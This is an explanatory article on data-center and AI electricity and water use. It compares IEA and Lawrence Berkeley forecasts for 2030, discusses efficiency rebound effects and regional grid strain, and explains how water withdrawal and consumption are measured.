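Better chips were part of the reason, and so was the move to the cloud. A server in a company's back room may sit idle for much of the day while still drawing power, whereas a cloud provider can share its machines among many customers and keep them busy. Cloud data centers also waste less electricity on cooling. In 2020 the average data center used 58% more electricity than its computers needed, compared with about 10% more for cloud providers.

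Some of these savings can happen only once. Cutting the overhead from 58% to 10% reduces a data center's total electricity use by 30%, but removing the remaining overhead would save only another 9%. Masanet and colleagues thought efficiency could offset roughly one more doubling of computing, and warned that energy use could grow strongly after that unless governments and companies prepared for it. Gujral and colleagues, who criticize this line of research, acknowledge that the studies were often more careful than the public story that followed them.

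### Why the savings no longer keep up

Data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization. That is more than twice the 2018 estimate, but the two totals come from different research groups, so comparing them is only a rough guide to growth. Electricity use at data centers built mainly for AI rose by 50% in 2025.

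This happened while the energy needed for a given AI task was falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. If each task takes a tenth of the energy and total energy use still rises by half, the data centers must be doing 15 times as much work. The major AI providers reported about three times as many active users, so each user would account for about five times as much work as before. The calculation is crude, partly because these data centers also train models.

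Harder tasks probably explain much of the increase. Making a video, or having an AI agent work through a long job, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Replacing a simple question with a task that needs 1,000 times the energy cancels out three years of tenfold annual efficiency gains. Simple questions add little to the total. The IEA calculates that replacing every ordinary internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use.

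Gujral and colleagues call this kind of growth a *rebound effect*, in which efficiency makes computing cheaper and companies and customers respond by using more. The falling cost of AI makes this plausible. Google reported getting over six times as much computing from each unit of electricity as it did five years earlier, yet its data centers used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023.

Gujral and colleagues ask five questions to judge whether an efficiency claim shows that the whole system is becoming sustainable. Is the claim about total use or only use per task? Does it include manufacturing, water and local effects? What happens to the savings? Has the burden fallen or moved elsewhere? Is there a binding limit on total use?

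Patterson and colleagues predicted that total carbon emissions from training would level off and then fall by 2030 if the whole field used efficient models, chips designed for AI, and cloud data centers in places with clean electricity. As evidence, they reported that AI's share of Google's energy use stayed at 10–15% in sample weeks from 2019, 2020 and 2021. But Google's total energy use was growing, so a steady share still meant more energy for AI. About three-fifths of Google's AI energy went to inference, which the forecast did not cover. The IEA's figures do not separate training from inference, so they cannot show whether the forecast was right.

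Gujral and colleagues' argument is also incomplete. They show that efficiency and energy use have risen together, but not how much of the growth in energy use efficiency caused. Better models would have attracted more users even if the cost per task had stayed the same. Without the efficiency gains, today's services would need far more electricity, if companies could afford to offer them at all.

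They would also count data-center growth as sustainable only if it reduces total environmental burdens. They want developers to prove this before expanding, and they suggest capping electricity use and giving priority to socially useful computing when power is scarce. Whether such limits are worthwhile depends partly on how AI affects energy use outside data centers, which is very uncertain. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. It also estimates that known uses of AI could save about 3% of the world's energy by then, if the barriers to wider adoption are removed.

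### Forecasts for 2030

The IEA now expects the world's data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of all electricity. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2026), estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. It forecasts 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with a full range of 521–843 TWh. This forecast updates one the laboratory published in December 2024.

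This is another bottom-up estimate. The team takes sales data and forecasts for servers and AI chips, assumes an AI server lasts five years, estimates the average power it draws, and then adds the electricity for cooling and other overhead.

The result depends heavily on assumptions about server use and idle power. The main forecast assumes that in 2030 AI servers used for inference will run at 20% of capacity on average and draw 20% of their maximum power when idle. Raising both figures to 30% increases the forecast from 649 to 782 TWh, a difference of more than two-thirds of the electricity all US data centers used in 2024.

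The chip numbers are uncertain as well. Some recent forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 are up to 50% lower than earlier ones, partly because each new chip is larger and more powerful. Smith and colleagues also assume that all custom AI chips, such as Google's, go to data centers in the United States. Some go to other countries, so this assumption makes the US forecast too high, though nobody has the data to say by how much.

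The US and world forecasts are hard to reconcile:

| Data-center electricity, TWh | 2024 | 2030 forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| World (IEA) | about 415 | 950 | about 535 |
| United States (Smith and colleagues) | 192 | 649 | 457 |
| All other countries, by subtraction | about 223 | about 301 | about 78 |

If both forecasts were right, data centers outside the United States would add only about 78 TWh in six years, even though they used more electricity than the American ones in 2024. At least one forecast is probably wrong. The IEA thinks shortages of chips, grid connections and power equipment make very fast growth less likely in the next few years. Smith and colleagues did not model major changes in supply chains or in the power available from the grid, so their 649 TWh is closer to what the expected equipment would use if companies can get power for all of it.

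Even past energy use is uncertain. A Harvard-led study found that 403 of the largest US data centers used 82 TWh in the year from May 2024 and caused 25.7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026). Another account of the research, Deccan Chronicle's *US Hyperscale Data Centres Consumed Nearly 100 TWh of Power* (2026), gives a higher figure in its headline.

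### Growth in a few places

Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote the 2020 study with Masanet, thinks talk of an explosion in electricity demand is misleading. His main example in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association* (Koomey, 2026) is Ohio, where only one of four major utility areas has seen significant growth in recent years. Some other states, including Virginia and Texas, also have areas where demand is growing fast, but in many states it is not growing. Total US electricity use did not grow between 2018 and 2023, then rose by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. Data centers account for only part of that increase.

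This is a useful correction to claims about the whole country, but it does not show that efficiency is containing AI's energy use, because data centers can grow very fast while remaining a small part of national demand. It is also weak evidence about 2030. Under Smith and colleagues' forecast, data centers alone would add an average of about 76 TWh a year, or 1.9% of the country's 2024 electricity use, which is close to the recent growth from all causes combined.

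Concentration can also make the problem worse locally, because spare capacity on a power line in one state does not help a crowded grid in another. According to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a summary on a Chinese finance site, the IEA warned in November 2026 that data-center investment was pushing grids close to their limits and that fewer than 100 projects could need as much power as Britain uses at its peak.

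### What counts as using water

Estimates of data centers' water use can differ widely because people mean different things by "use". *Withdrawal* is the water taken from a river, lake or underground source. *Consumption* is the part that does not come back, usually because it evaporates. If a data center takes 100 million liters from a river and returns 20 million, it withdraws 100 million and consumes 80 million. Withdrawals matter even when most of the water returns, because the river has less water in the meantime.

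*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) also separates the water used at the data center from the water used to generate its electricity. Many power plants need water for cooling, and water evaporates from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Making data center equipment also takes water.

Data centers that cool by evaporation usually use most of their on-site water for cooling. Liquid or air carries heat from the servers to a second loop, which takes it outside. In a cooling tower, warm water falls through moving air, and some of it evaporates and carries off the heat. A dry cooler blows air over sealed pipes, so no water evaporates.

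Dry coolers work only when the outside air is cooler than the liquid in the pipes. Some new AI servers can run with liquid as warm as 45°C, which would let a dry cooler work in air of up to about 40°C. Most places are cooler than that most of the time, so AI data centers could use less water on site than older ones. But a company that claims to have "closed-loop" cooling may not be using less water, because the loop around the servers can be closed while a cooling tower outside still evaporates water. Even a closed loop needs water to fill it.

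Saving water on site can also increase water use at power plants. Suppose that for each kilowatt-hour of computing, one data center consumes 1 liter of water on site and needs 1.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity in total, while another consumes no water on site but needs 1.4 kilowatt-hours because its cooling is less efficient. If the power plants consume 2 liters per kilowatt-hour, the first data center's total is 3.4 liters and the second's is 2.8. If the plants consume 6 liters, the totals are 8.2 and 8.4, so the second is slightly worse. These numbers are invented, but assumptions about electricity, especially hydropower, can change which data center uses less water overall.

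### How much researchers can know about water

Someone who knows a data center's cooling design, computing load and local weather can reasonably estimate its on-site water use, but the public often lacks this information. Many large operators also do not report water use for individual sites.

Companies are more likely to publish average water use for all their data centers, in liters per kilowatt-hour of computing. Koomey reviewed the 20 largest operators and found that seven published no such figure. Some of the others measured withdrawal, some measured consumption, and some did not say which. The standard measure also treats drinking water and recycled wastewater alike. Amazon Web Services, which had the lowest average, funded the review, though the researchers say they had full control over it.

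Average water use per kilowatt-hour, like energy per AI query, doesn't measure total use. If a company halves its water use per kilowatt-hour but triples the electricity it uses for computing, its total water use rises by 50%. A company can also have a low overall average while using a lot of water in a dry area.

Masanet found 31 studies that estimate water use for whole regions or countries, 90% of them published since 2023. To see how much their methods matter, he applied the range of choices in US studies to one American example. The highest result was about 24 times the lowest. Two estimates are therefore hard to compare unless both say what they count, though this does not mean that every published estimate could be wrong by that much. He found that many of the studies were reasonably open about their methods but did not justify them well, used unrepresentative data, or were unclear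 about hydropower.

Better disclosure would help, and the European Union is starting to require it. But ordinary businesses in the United States may own about 13,000 midsize data centers, which use about as much water for their size as the large ones do. Masanet expects many of these businesses may never publish their water use, so researchers will still have to estimate it.
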